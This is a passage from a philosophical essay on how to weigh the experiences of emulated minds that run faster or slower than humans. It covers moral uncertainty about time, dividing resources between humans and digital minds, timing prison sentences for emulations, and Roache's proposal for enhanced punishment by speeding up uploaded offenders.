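The AI's pain counts about 201 times as much as the human's. But you could also start by setting the AI's minute at 1. The human's is then a thousandth on the subjective-time view and 1 on the objective-time view, which gives an average of

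(0.2 × 0.001) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.8002.

Now the AI's pain counts only 1 / 0.8002, or about 1.25, times as much. Both calculations use the same beliefs and the same two patients, but the answers differ by a factor of 160.

Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another. You pick one and call the amount inside x. The other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so swapping seems better. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is treating x as a fixed unit, when it is the smaller amount in one case and the larger amount in the other. You can avoid this by counting in dollars, but there is no obvious equivalent of dollars for two moral views. You can use each view to compare the AI's pain with the human's, but you can't use either to work out whether a minute of human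 pain is as bad on one view as on the other.

Uncertainty about k doesn't cause this problem. If you accept the subjective-time view but don't know whether a computer is running at k = 1,000 or k = 1, you can measure every pain in subjective minutes. With a 20% chance of the higher speed, the AI's pain counts on average 200.8 times as much as it would at k = 1.

When k is small, the choice of unit hardly matters. The first row of the table uses roughly the highest flicker ratio for the pied flycatcher as a speed factor.

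| Speed factor | Weight if we fix the human's pain | Weight if we fix the other mind's pain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 201 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | about 200,000 | 1.25 |

The weight grows without limit as k increases if human pain is the unit, but it can never exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, if the other mind's pain is the unit.

The most natural response, holding the value of human pain fixed across the two views, depends on who is choosing. We would choose human pain because we know what it's like and the two views have never disagreed about it, but an emulation that has always run at k = 1,000 could say the same about its own pain. Suppose the human's pain is ten times as intense as the emulation's. A human helper who fixes the value of human pain should treat the emulation first, since 201 is more than 10. An emulated helper who fixes the value of its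 own kind of pain should treat the human first, since 1.25 is less than 10. The two helpers agree about all the facts and are equally unsure about ethics, so it's hard to see why they should reach opposite decisions. A human helper who was later uploaded would know both kinds of pain, so this response wouldn't tell them which to fix.

You could instead rescale the two views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. This removes the dependence on units, but with only two options you would always choose the one favoured by the view you find more probable. In this example you would treat the human first, even if k were a million. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar way of comparing the preferences of different agents, and object that it could give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Likewise, rescaling gives as much weight to a view on which almost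 nothing is at stake as to one on which an enormous amount is.

A simpler version is to act on whichever view you think more likely. If you gave the subjective-time view a 20% chance of being right, you would ignore it altogether, even when following it would mean giving up almost nothing.

We can also avoid a common scale by imagining delegates who bargain on behalf of each view. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is, and the delegates trade votes. The objective-time delegates might let the AI go first when the human would wait only a minute longer, in return for support on other decisions. This seems the most sensible approach to a long series of decisions, though it gives no exact weight for the AI's pain and the outcome depends on the bargaining rules.

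None of these responses is fully satisfying. I wouldn't rely on either figure, 201 or 1.25, without a reason for choosing the unit it's based on.

### Dividing resources between humans and digital minds

We may not need an exact weight for fast minds to decide how to divide a large amount of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for ordinary humans it might be over 90% as good as having everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that even a tiny share would far exceed what we have today.

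The compromise works whether subjective or objective time is the right measure. If digital welfare is proportional to computing power, giving up 0.01% of the resources reduces the total by 0.01%, whether we count minds or subjective years. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest minimum shares for humans, including at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe for each person. For eight billion people that comes to 0.0008%, so the compromise would cover it twelve times over.

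Dividing resources person by person would be harder. If the state paid everyone's living costs, an emulation at k = 1,000 could claim a thousand times as much as one at k = 1, and any emulation could increase its claim by speeding itself up. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the same problem with copying. They think societies would limit reproduction if humans could have a baby every few minutes, and that similar limits could be fair for digital minds. A state could likewise pay for every emulation to run at k = 1 and let emulations buy any extra speed themselves.

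The arrangement would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions happen as often in digital time as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At k = 1,000, an upheaval that happens once a century in digital time would come every five weeks by our calendar. They think human security would need extremely stable institutions, perhaps with AI systems that enforce treaties.

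The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that humans would get 90% of the benefit from 0.01% of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom don't explain this figure, as the Arb Research post notes. Presumably they mean that extra wealth adds less and less to an already wonderful life. That is plausible for people who stay biological. But Bostrom and Shulman also expect that people who upload could think orders of magnitude faster. If the resources needed rise roughly in proportion to speed, each extra unit of wealth adds as much subjective life as the one before. On the subjective-time view, an uploaded human with 0.01% of the resources might live only a ten-thousandth as long as they would with all of them. Whether they would mind depends on how much people value living a million years longer.

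## Should a prison sentence be counted in the prisoner's own time?

When the only aim is to relieve pain, everyone agrees that less of it is better, but courts impose hardship on purpose and try to impose the right amount. A court that timed a fast emulation's sentence by the wrong clock could punish the emulation a thousand times too much or too little.

Suppose a court sentences an emulation at k = 1,000 to two years in a virtual cell, on a computer the state controls, for stealing from bank accounts. If the court means two calendar years, the emulation spends 2,000 subjective years in the cell. If it means two subjective years, the emulation is released after about 17.5 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked the same question about a four-year sentence. For a slow emulation at k = 0.01, two calendar years would feel like about a week, and two subjective years would take 200 calendar years.

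| Prisoner | Subjective time in two calendar years | Calendar time needed for two subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 years | 2 years |
| Emulation at k = 1,000 | 2,000 years | about 17.5 hours |
| Emulation at k = 0.01 | about 7 days | 200 years |

If a fast emulation's simulated brain ages as a real one does, a sentence of two calendar years may be a life sentence. A prisoner who entered at 30 and had a lifespan of 80 years would die in prison after 18 calendar days.

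Legal scholars seem to have written little about sentencing emulations, but they have argued at length about whether two humans who serve the same term receive the same punishment. Much of that argument also applies to emulations.

### Does the same term mean the same punishment?

Retributivists think offenders deserve punishment for what they have done, and most think a worse crime deserves a harsher punishment. To apply this, a court has to know how harsh a punishment is. *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (Kolber, 2009) argues that this depends on how the prisoner experiences it. Kolber imagines two people, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber thinks Sensitive's punishment is harsher and that we shouldn't pretend the two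 are equal. He doesn't conclude that Sensitive should get out sooner, since there may be practical reasons to give everyone the same term.

Suppose a community punishes theft with electric shocks, and a given voltage hurts a person who weighs 100 pounds far more than one who weighs 300. It would be unfair to give every thief the same voltage. Kolber thinks that voltage, like the floor area of a cell, is only a rough guide to what matters. A calendar year may be another rough guide. Every human experiences about the same amount of time in a year, so courts have had no reason to use anything else.

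Kolber's main argument starts from the ordinary moral rule that you shouldn't knowingly cause someone serious distress without a justification. If something in a prison's water made the inmates anxious, and the warden could stop it by closing a valve, leaving the valve open would be wrong. Courts have to follow the same rule. A court that sentences the fast emulation to two calendar years knows that the emulation will experience 2,000 years in a cell, so the court has to justify all 2,000.

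The court might say that it intended only two years of punishment, and that the rest is a side effect of the prisoner's speed. Kolber rejects a similar defence of human sentences. He compares courts that ignore differences between prisoners to an executioner who refuses to recognise that his method is excruciating. The court might also say that the emulation knew the law and could have foreseen what two calendar years would be like. But Kolber points out that if left-handed murderers got two years and right-handed murderers got twenty, the law would be unfair even if everyone knew it in advance.

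Some retributivists use desert only to set an upper limit on punishment, and let courts choose a sentence below it for other reasons. This allows moderate differences in how bad a sentence is for different prisoners. If a murderer deserves at most forty years, Sensitive's twenty-year term is within the limit even if it is as bad for Sensitive as thirty years would be for Insensitive. But it doesn't allow a difference of a factor of a thousand, because no plausible limit for theft is anywhere near 2,000 years.

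These arguments require a court to justify the experience it imposes, but they don't settle how to measure that experience. Someone who holds the objective-time view could accept them all and still say that two calendar years in a cell are as much hardship for a fast emulation as for a human. By that measure, a sentence of 17.5 hours is far too lenient. The objective-time view seems no more believable for prison than it was for headaches. Over two calendar years, the human and the emulation would have the same thoughts about being locked up each time they went to bed, but the human would go to bed about 730 times and the emulation about 730,000 times.

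The subjective-time view doesn't require courts to shorten a sentence because it feels long. Time probably seems to pass slowly for many prisoners, as it does for sad people in general, but a human for whom two years pass slowly has still served two subjective years. Mogensen doubts that felt duration in itself makes an experience worse. A court could agree with him and still use k to count a fast prisoner's time.

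Measuring only distress gives strange results for very long sentences, because prisoners get used to prison. Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, cites John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur, who argue that people adapt well to many features of prison life. Suppose a prisoner's distress starts at a rate of 1 per subjective year and falls towards a level r that never goes away, with the gap shrinking by 63% each year. After T subjective years, the total distress is

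rT + (1 − r)(1 − e^(−T)).

If the distress fades completely, so that r = 0, it adds up to 0.86 over two years of prison and 1 over 2,000 years, so the longer sentence would be only about 16% harsher. If a tenth of the distress never fades, the longer sentence is about 205 times as harsh. Nobody knows how a prisoner would feel in its thousandth year. But even if it were perfectly calm after the first few years, it's hard to believe that the remaining centuries would add almost nothing to the punishment. They would still take away the life it could have had outside, and Kolber's critics think we should measure this kind of loss.

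### Can we count lost liberty in subjective years?

Gray distinguishes punishment from suffering. Prisoners often suffer, but Gray argues that a punishment is just if the offender deserves it, and that the state doesn't have to measure the suffering. Gray cites the philosopher Jean Hampton, who described punishment as a disruption of the freedom to pursue what one wants. Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, lists things that prison objectively takes away, such as freedom of movement, job prospects and normal family life. Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, accept that people experience punishment differently, but deny that this is critically relevant to how a liberal democracy should design and justify its institutions for retributive punishment.

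These views don't have to favour calendar time, even though two calendar years in a cell may look like the same loss of liberty for everyone. The critics object to measuring punishment by how the prisoner feels, and k isn't a feeling. Even if an emulation at k = 1,000 didn't mind prison at all, two calendar years there would take away 2,000 years of its own time, in which it could have worked, explored and seen its friends.

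Speed is also easier to measure than distress. Kolber admits that finding out how much each prisoner suffers would be difficult and expensive, though he notes that courts already estimate pain and emotional distress when they award damages for injuries. Measuring suffering might be easier with emulations. *Rules*, the chapter on law in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, suggests that even shallow readings of emulations' minds could help to determine pain, intent and lies. But a court could find k in the computer's records without reading anyone's mind.

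Simons accepts some adjustments for differences between prisoners. He thinks it is legitimate to give a seven-foot, 350-pound prisoner a slightly larger cell. He also agrees with Kolber that it's crude to fine everyone the same amount for the same crime. The same fine takes a much bigger share of a poor person's money, just as a calendar year in prison takes far more subjective time from a fast emulation than from a human. In these respects, speed seems more like body size or wealth than like claustrophobia.

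Simons argues that the state isn't responsible for every prisoner's sensitivities. If a rich person suffers more in prison because they're used to comfort, the state needn't make up for it. But the state runs the computer that an emulated prisoner lives on, so it controls how fast the prisoner runs. A state that uploaded prisoners to make their sentences more severe, an idea discussed on the Practical Ethics blog, would clearly be responsible for the result. A state that knows how fast a prisoner runs and chooses not to slow them down seems responsible too.

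Simons also objects that Kolber's view could lead to wildly unequal sentences. Counting subjective time would do the same, since the fast emulation would serve 17.5 hours and the slow one 200 years, which is 100,000 times as long. But if we count calendar time, the fast emulation loses 100,000 times as much of its life as the slow one. Sentences that are equal by one measure are enormously unequal by the other, so we need a reason to care more about one of them.

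Simons thinks the difference between two sentences should depend mostly on the crimes, not on how the prisoners react to prison. If a typical robber deserves 100 units of punishment and a typical murderer 800, a very sensitive robber might get 99 and a very insensitive one 101, but neither should get 800. Suppose the typical sentences are two years for robbery and sixteen for murder. If we count calendar time, a robber at k = 1,000 loses 125 times as many subjective years of life as a human murderer, so the robber's speed affects the punishment far more than the crime does.

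#### The five-minute sentence

One of Simons's examples seems to count against an overnight sentence. He imagines a machine that takes five minutes to give an offender the illusion of having spent ten years in prison without seeing family or friends. Simons thinks most of us would say the offender hasn't been adequately punished. An emulation released after 17.5 hours might seem just as inadequately punished.

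But the machine might only implant memories of ten years that nobody lived through, whereas the emulation lives through two years in its cell. Any friends who run at the same speed miss it for two years. If it can expect to live for 80 subjective years, it has lost 2.5% of its life, as a human would have. The offender in the machine has lost only five minutes and still has the next ten years to enjoy.

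The machine might instead speed up the offender's brain about a million times, so that they really lived through ten years of prison in five minutes, though the separation from family would be an illusion. It's much less obvious that this offender has escaped punishment.

#### What the emulation misses

Equality before the law may not require humans and emulations to serve equal calendar terms. Gray distinguishes objective proportionality, which requires a punishment to fit the crime, from comparative proportionality, which requires equal punishments for people who commit the same crime in similar circumstances. He thinks the second follows from the first. If he is right, a court can't set an emulation's sentence for theft just by matching the two calendar years a human thief got. It has to decide how much liberty the thief deserves to lose, and then how long this prisoner must be held to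 lose that much.

Kolber argues that anyone who measures punishment by lost liberty must compare the prisoner's life inside prison with the life they would have had outside. For a fast emulation, this comparison depends on how fast the people and events in its life run.

| What the emulation misses | Two subjective years at k = 1,000 | Two calendar years at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life with friends who run at k = 1,000 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
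| Weekly phone calls from a human friend | one at most | about 104 |
| A human child growing up | less than a day | 2 years |

An overnight sentence may take too little from an emulation whose life is mostly among humans, since it might miss nothing it had been looking forward to. But it still loses two years of its own time in which it could have been free to think, read, make things and go where it likes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a company that confines Emma, an innocent emulation, to a research centre and a set of virtual environments. The confinement curtails her freedom even when she isn't trying to escape, as it would for a human prisoner. Someone who measures punishment by lost liberty should therefore count all the time an emulation experiences in its cell, not just the appointments it misses.

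Calendar time has another problem if prisoners must be aware of their punishment. Kolber thinks that a prisoner in a coma isn't receiving retributive punishment. Simons agrees that a burden can't count as punishment if the offender is unaware of it. Suppose a technician pauses the emulation right after sentencing and restarts it two calendar years later. By the calendar, it has served its full term without experiencing any of it. The slow emulation would have experienced only a week.

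### Protecting people who live at other speeds

Prison also prevents people from committing crimes while they are inside. Kolber accepts that this benefit depends little on how prisoners experience confinement. For example, locking up a car thief protects cars whether the thief is miserable or content.

Protection depends on how long potential victims are safe by their own clocks. An overnight sentence protects humans for 17.5 hours. If the emulation's potential victims are other emulations running at k = 1,000, the same sentence protects them for two years of their own time.

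A fast offender can also do more harm per calendar year. Suppose a human thief and an emulated thief who runs a thousand times faster each commit one theft per subjective year of freedom. Two calendar years in prison would prevent two thefts by the human and 2,000 by the emulation. Two subjective years would prevent two thefts by each, but the emulation would then resume stealing a thousand times per calendar year. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a fast thief still has to wait for human victims to answer emails and for banks to move money.

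So humans may need protection from a fast offender for much longer than 17.5 hours, but the offender doesn't have to be awake in a cell for that time. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) conclude that the law could recognise some dangerous AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence and still let us switch them off, if the switch suspended a system and saved its state instead of deleting it. A suspended AI poses no danger and experiences nothing. They compare suspension to quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment, which restrict people's liberty to protect the public and aren't meant as punishment.

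Alexander and Simon also claim that an AI loses no future opportunities by being suspended. They think suspension is a smaller loss than dreamless sleep, since we age while we sleep. That may be true if the suspension is short and everyone the AI knows is human, but not if the AI is an emulation with fast friends, who would live through 2,000 subjective years during a two-year suspension.

Courts that balance one person's rights against another's usually look for the least restrictive measure that works. For some emulations, that may be something gentler than suspension. Alexander and Simon suggest that a quarantined AI might be able to live in a virtual reality of its choice if the risk of escape isn't too high. The thief could live with its friends in their fast virtual world, cut off from human bank accounts. This would protect humans for as long as the quarantine lasted, but it wouldn't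 protect the other emulations there.

### What would-be offenders fear

Kolber and Gray disagree about what punishment is, but they agree that deterrence depends on how much people expect to suffer. An emulation at k = 1,000 thinking about stealing would presumably imagine the sentence in its own time, just as we would in ours.

A sentence of 2,000 years would not necessarily deter a fast emulation a thousand times as well as a sentence of two. Kolber notes growing evidence that longer sentences add only limited deterrence for humans. If the prospect of two years in a cell doesn't stop someone, another 1,998 may not either, especially if they don't expect to get caught. People who punish in order to deter also count the prisoner's suffering as a harm, so they should want the shortest sentence that works. For the fast emulation, that sentence is very unlikely to be as long as two calendar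 years, which it would experience as 2,000.

Two calendar years may be too short for the slow emulation, since it would experience only a week in a cell. In Kolber's example, the best sentence for dumping hazardous waste is two years for people who are mildly claustrophobic and four years for everyone else. If everyone gets three and a half years, the sentence is too long for the first group and too short for the second. With emulations, the best calendar terms could differ by a factor of 100,000.

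Counting calendar years would also let offenders avoid most of their punishment. An emulation under house arrest on its own computer could slow itself down to k = 0.01 and get through two calendar years in about a week of its own time. If the court counted subjective years instead, an emulation that lived among humans could speed itself up, serve two years overnight and return to work before anyone noticed it was gone. It would still have spent two years locked up, but a court that wanted its absence to be part of the punishment would have to control its speed.

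None of this necessarily applies to AI systems that don't copy a human brain. An emulation has the fears of the person it copies, but these other systems might not mind confinement. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, reports the argument that punishment could deter an AI only if we programmed it to be averse to punishment, which could mean creating artificial suffering.

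### Time to change

If the aim is to reform prisoners, they need time to think about what they did and to learn to live differently. An emulation thinks and learns in subjective time. In 17.5 hours, the fast emulation could finish a two-year course in bookkeeping or get over a gambling addiction, if it had teachers and counsellors who also ran at k = 1,000. A human counsellor would be almost useless, since a one-hour session would last six weeks for the emulation. The slow emulation would have only one subjective week to change during two calendar years.

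A longer sentence isn't always better. After 2,000 years, the fast emulation might not remember the theft, and it might have changed so much that it would be strange to still blame it. Kolber mentions that prisoners with severe dementia may be unsuitable subjects for retributive punishment, and a prisoner who forgot the crime centuries ago might be unsuitable for similar reasons. Nobody knows how well a copy of a human mind would cope with living that long, especially in a cell.

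Rehabilitation doesn't require a fixed term in either subjective or objective time. Kolber suggests directly measuring how far a prisoner has reformed, instead of inferring it from their experience of prison. A court could release the emulation once it was no longer likely to steal, which might take a month or ten years of its own time. Alexander and Simon consider compulsory retraining for dangerous AI persons, by analogy with compulsory psychiatric treatment, though they expect it to be controversial and think courts should examine it very closely. For an emulation, retraining might mean editing its mind, which could take no subjective or objective time.

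### A punishment the public can see

Some people think punishment should express society's condemnation of a crime. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described it as a symbolic way of getting back at the criminal. Simons argues that on such theories, it's crucial that the public sees the penalty as proportionate to the blame. Most humans probably wouldn't see a sentence served overnight that way, and the thief would be out before some of the victims had heard about the conviction.

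This is the best argument for calendar time, but it depends on the public not thinking about what the sentence involves. Kolber describes an imaginary punishment called "truncation", in which the offender stands upright while a blade flies past six feet above the ground, missing short people and beheading very tall ones. If you hear only that a court has sentenced someone to truncation, you can't tell how strongly it condemns them. The same is true if a court gives an emulation two calendar years and you don't know the emulation's speed. Once you know that k = 1,000, the court seems to be treating stealing as worse than any murder a human has gone to prison for.

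Kolber adds that offenders don't deserve to have their punishment set by an ill-informed public, any more than innocent people deserve to have their guilt decided by an ill-informed jury. Simons partly agrees. He thinks that if people were simply attached to the conventional names of punishments, we should be cautious about deferring to them. A court could help by announcing the sentence as "two years of the prisoner's life, which will take 17.5 hours".

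People might still feel cheated by a lenient sentence, and it would be harmful if they stopped trusting the courts, even if they were mistaken. But *Till I can get my satisfaction* points out that punishment also communicates how much suffering we can justify. A society that kept a thief in a cell for 2,000 years would give its emulated citizens reason to think their lives mattered little to it.

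Emulated citizens running at k = 1,000 are part of the public too. An overnight sentence lasts two years for them, and they can follow all of it. If the thief serves two calendar years, generations of them could live and die without anyone remembering what the sentence was for.

Offenders may also need to understand that they are being condemned. The philosopher Antony Duff, whom both Kolber and Simons cite, thinks punishment should communicate censure to offenders and persuade them to reform. The offender's own time matters for that purpose, because the slow emulation might not be able to absorb the message in its week.

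### Running the prisoner at human speed

The court could avoid choosing between objective and subjective time by running the emulation at k = 1 for two calendar years. The prisoner would then serve two years by either measure, and the amount of hardship would be the same on both views. The human public would see a two-year sentence, and victims would have two years without the thief. This would also work for the slow emulation, which would serve two years instead of 200.

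Running a prisoner at human speed also makes it possible to protect its legal rights. At k = 1,000, an emulation held for six months before trial would wait 500 subjective years. If it appealed against a sentence of two subjective years, it would have served the sentence before a human judge had read the papers. If a guard mistreated it, an inspector who came the following week would arrive 19 subjective years after the event. Courts could also avoid most of these problems by pausing prisoners before trial and during appeals, or by using judges and inspectors who ran at the same speed as the prisoners.

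The main harm is to an emulation whose friends also run at k = 1,000. They live for 2,000 years while it serves its two-year sentence. By the end of the first day, they have lived without it for nearly three years. If they age as humans do, most of them will be dead within a month. If they don't age, they may have forgotten the prisoner, and their language may have changed beyond recognition. A human separated from friends for that long and released today would have entered prison at about the time of the Roman emperor Tiberius.

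The friends could slow down to visit, but a one-hour visit at k = 1 would take them away from everyone else for six weeks. If they ran at k = 1 for the whole two years, they would lose the rest of their world as well, even though they haven't committed a crime.

Simons counts the loss of relationships among the objective deprivations of prison, though he says the state needn't reduce a prisoner's sentence because they have an unusually large circle of close friends and miss them badly. The state directly causes this emulation's loss of relationships by slowing it down. A court that cared about objective deprivation should therefore treat two years at human speed as a much harsher sentence for this emulation than for a human.

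The table compares the ways of serving the sentence.

| How the emulation serves its sentence | Prisoner's subjective time in the cell | Time that passes for humans | Time that passes for friends at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At k = 1,000 until it has served two subjective years | 2 years | 17.5 hours | 2 years |
| At k = 1,000 for two calendar years | 2,000 years | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| At k = 1 for two calendar years | 2 years | 2 years | 2,000 years |
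| At k = 1,000 for 17.5 hours, then paused for the rest of two calendar years | 2 years | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Paused for two calendar years | none | 2 years | 2,000 years |

In every arrangement, a thousand times as much time passes for the friends as for humans, so no sentence can keep the emulation away from both groups for two years of each group's own time. An intermediate speed reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At k = 100, the emulation's two subjective years take about a week of human time, during which the friends live for 20 years.

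The best choice seems to depend on where the emulation lives. If it works with humans and has a human family, running it at k = 1 gives it almost exactly the sentence a human would get. If its whole life is in a fast virtual world, serving two subjective years at full speed is closer to a human's sentence, because its friends and family will be two years older when it comes home. Emulations with ties to both worlds would be harder to sentence fairly.

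### Separate terms for hardship and protection

Much of the difficulty arises because a single term has to serve several purposes. The court could instead set two terms. The first would impose hardship, measured in subjective time and fixed by the seriousness of the theft. The second would protect the people at risk, measured in their time, and last only as long as the emulation remained dangerous. In this case, the emulation might spend two subjective years in a cell, go home the next morning, and be barred from human financial systems for the next two calendar years.

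Kolber observes that if we confined people only to prevent crime and reform them, we would have to make their conditions as good as we could without spending too much or making the confinement ineffective. This would be more like preventive detention than prison. So the emulation shouldn't stay in its cell after the first term. The restrictions in the second term should also be narrow, because at k = 1,000 they last 2,000 subjective years. Losing all contact with humans for that long might be a great hardship if the emulation had a human sister or daughter, while losing access to other people's bank accounts would not be.

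The state could impose extra punishment and call it protection. Human law tries to limit this risk with procedural safeguards. For example, the US Supreme Court requires clear and convincing evidence before a state can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. Alexander and Simon propose that a board of humans and AI persons should review each quarantined AI's case. If the AI was unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it.

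The review schedule would also have to be set in either subjective or objective time. A paused emulation won't notice the wait for a review, though its fast friends will. If it's awake at k = 1,000 under restrictions, a yearly review comes once every thousand subjective years. To review its case every subjective year, the board would have to make a new decision about every nine hours, day and night. The human members couldn't keep that up, so either emulated members would have to decide most cases or the emulation would have to slow down.

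## Would it be permissible to speed up a prisoner to lengthen the punishment?

In August 2013, a court in England gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old they had starved, beaten and killed. In a blog post the same day, *Enhanced punishment* (2013), the philosopher Rebecca Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate" and looked for ways technology could make such sentences harsher. One was to upload the offender's mind and run it a million times faster than a brain, so it could serve 1,000 years in less than a day.

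The emulated thief in the earlier examples was already fast when it stole, and the court only had to decide how to count its time. Here the state would speed up an offender to punish them for longer.

### What Roache suggested

The post describes four possibilities:

- Doctors could extend offenders' lives, so that life imprisonment meant several hundred years.
- Technicians could upload an offender and speed up the upload. At k = 1,000,000, a sentence of 1,000 years takes about eight and three-quarter hours (Roache, following Bostrom, says eight and a half). A few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation.
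- Prisons could use research on the sense of time to make sentences pass as slowly as possible.
- Robots could replace guards. Roache thought prisons had to keep inmates fairly content for the sake of the staff, and robots would remove that limit.

In a 2014 interview with Aeon magazine, Roache also imagined a pill that would make someone feel as if they were serving a 1,000-year sentence.

In *The future of punishment* (2014), Roache says that she endorses none of these methods and is considering them as an exercise in philosophy. Some critics didn't believe her. Ari Schulman complained in The New Atlantis that the post gave detailed reasons for doing terrible things to prisoners and no ethical reasons against doing them. The post does end by admitting that people could debate what counts as humane, but it reads like an argument for harsher sentences. Roache later accepted that it was unusually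 emotional and didn't explain the difference between raising an idea and endorsing it.

Still, she never recommended uploading anyone. In the post she seriously doubted that uploading could ever be a practicable punishment, and in her replies to readers she rejected torture. In 2013 she seems to have thought that the worst offenders deserved more punishment than they were getting, and to have been exploring how the law might impose it. By 2014 she said she had no interest in making punishment more severe in this way, but expected that someone would eventually argue for it.

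### A pill would not lengthen the sentence

Newspapers and critics tended to discuss the pill and the upload together, but they do different things.

| Method | Time by the clock | Subjective duration |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life, with a 1,000-year sentence | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Upload at k = 1,000,000 | about 8 hours 46 minutes | 1,000 years |
| Time-distorting pill for one night | 8 hours | 8 hours |
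| Thirty years in a deliberately monotonous prison | 30 years | 30 years |

The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* describes a scenario in which prisoners take the pill and are released the following day. No pill could fit 1,000 years of thoughts into a night, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and would have to fire a million times faster than that. A real drug could only make the night feel longer, which changes felt duration, or leave the prisoner believing that centuries had passed, which changes judged duration. On the subjective-time view, the prisoner has served eight hours either way.

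Those eight hours could still be dreadful. Someone who believes that everyone they love died centuries ago will feel real grief, even though only hours have passed. Roache mentions in the interview that interrogators sometimes use constant or fluctuating light to stop people from knowing what time of day it is, which makes them more dependent and pliable. So there are good reasons to object to the pill, but they concern how intense the distress is and how the drug distorts the prisoner's sense of reality, not how long the sentence lasts.

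The pill also acts directly on the prisoner's brain, presumably without consent. Anders Sandberg, who was writing a paper on punishment with Roache, observed that most Western legal systems protect the body more strongly than freedom of movement. But *Retributivism and the Moral Enhancement of Criminals Through Brain Interventions* discusses Jesper Ryberg's argument that nothing prevents retributivists from accepting brain interventions as punishment. The objection to intervening in the brain doesn't obviously apply to somebody who is already an emulation, because moving them to a faster computer changes nothing about how their mind works.

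By contrast, the objection that 1,000 years is far too long applies to the upload and not to the pill. It presupposes the subjective-time view, because by the clock the upload spends less than nine hours in prison, which would be an absurdly light sentence for murder.

### Do the worst crimes call for longer sentences?

In *More cyborg justice*, Roache (2014) thinks retributivists have a problem. Anyone would choose thirty years in prison over what happened to Daniel, so his killers lost less than he did, and their punishment wasn't proportional to the crime. The law forbids the older ways of making up the difference, such as execution or physical pain. Roache isn't a pure retributivist, someone who thinks punishment is only about giving offenders what they deserve, but her initial sense is that pure retributivists would have to endorse using technology to make a punishment more severe if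 this could be done without making it inhumane.

David Wallace, commenting on the 2013 post, replied that states don't need new technology to inflict this much suffering, because they could use whips, racks and starvation diets. He argued that Britain doesn't use them because it thinks the state shouldn't inflict that much suffering on anyone, whatever they have done. Britain has therefore, in his view, already given up the idea that a punishment must match the victim's suffering.

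Roache answered that there may be a gap between the harshest sentences we have now and torture. But a punishment can become inhumane by going on too long, even if no single day of it is inhumane. A sped-up sentence may therefore not fit into this gap, even if each of its 365,000 ordinary days in prison meets every legal standard for food, exercise and medical care.

Roache's test could also show that a sentence is too harsh. If most people would rather suffer the crime than the sentence, the sentence takes more from the offender than the crime took from the victim. We can't say whether 1,000 years passes this test, because nobody has spent a century in a cell. So even if retributivists should want a sentence harsher than thirty years, it doesn't follow that they should want one of 1,000 years.

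Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, raised a dilemma. Most prisoners prefer life in prison to death, so extra years in prison may be better than no extra years. To be sure that the added time harmed the prisoner, the state would have to make it so unpleasant that it wasn't worth living through, which Schaefer considered psychological torture. The first half of the dilemma applies to an upload that returns to its old body in the evening. It has lost less than nine hours of its life outside and gained 1,000 years inside, so the sentence has benefited it if those years were even slightly worth having.

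That conclusion is hard to accept. Few people would volunteer to experience 1,000 years in a cell, even if the cell were comfortable and they would be home the same day. Perhaps refusing would be a mistake, or perhaps a long life without freedom can be bad even when each day of it is bearable. The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Roache replied that she didn't condone making prisoners' lives not worth living, but that a fitting sentence for such a crime shouldn't leave the offender much better off than death would, which leaves the state very little room between benefiting prisoners and torturing them.

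### Alone at a million times human speed

The most direct reply to Roache on the Oxford blog was Luke Davies's *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (2014), which argues that if a prisoner's mental processes speed up, nothing outside can keep pace with them. The state would then be confining people to their own thoughts, which Davies finds hard to distinguish from psychological torture.

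Davies made this argument about the pill, where it is weakest, because a drug probably wouldn't speed up the brain much. It is much stronger for an upload in a human prison. Suppose the upload watches an ordinary cell through a camera at k = 1,000,000. If a guard takes one second to say "good morning", the greeting lasts nearly twelve days for the upload. If the guard comes back six hours later, almost 700 years have passed for the upload.

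A virtual prison could run as fast as the prisoner, so that nothing in it would seem slow. It could have a library, a garden and a workshop. But the prisoner would also need company, and no human could provide it. A guard with a humanlike mind would have to run at the same speed and live through the sentence too. If guards retired after forty years, one post would need 25 of them in succession, and each career would last 21 minutes in the outside world. Prisoners could keep one another company, if there were enough of them. The cheapest prison would use software with no mind, as in Roache's suggestion about robots, but a prisoner who had only that software to talk to would be in solitary confinement for 1,000 years.

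Company might not be enough. Davies thinks that 1,000 years of virtual hard labour would cause severe psychological damage, even though it couldn't injure the prisoner's body. Sandberg is more optimistic about very long sentences because he thinks people adapt better than we expect and are good at finding hope in minor things. Davies agrees that evidence could settle the matter, but we have none about sentences that last centuries, and collecting it would mean putting someone through one.

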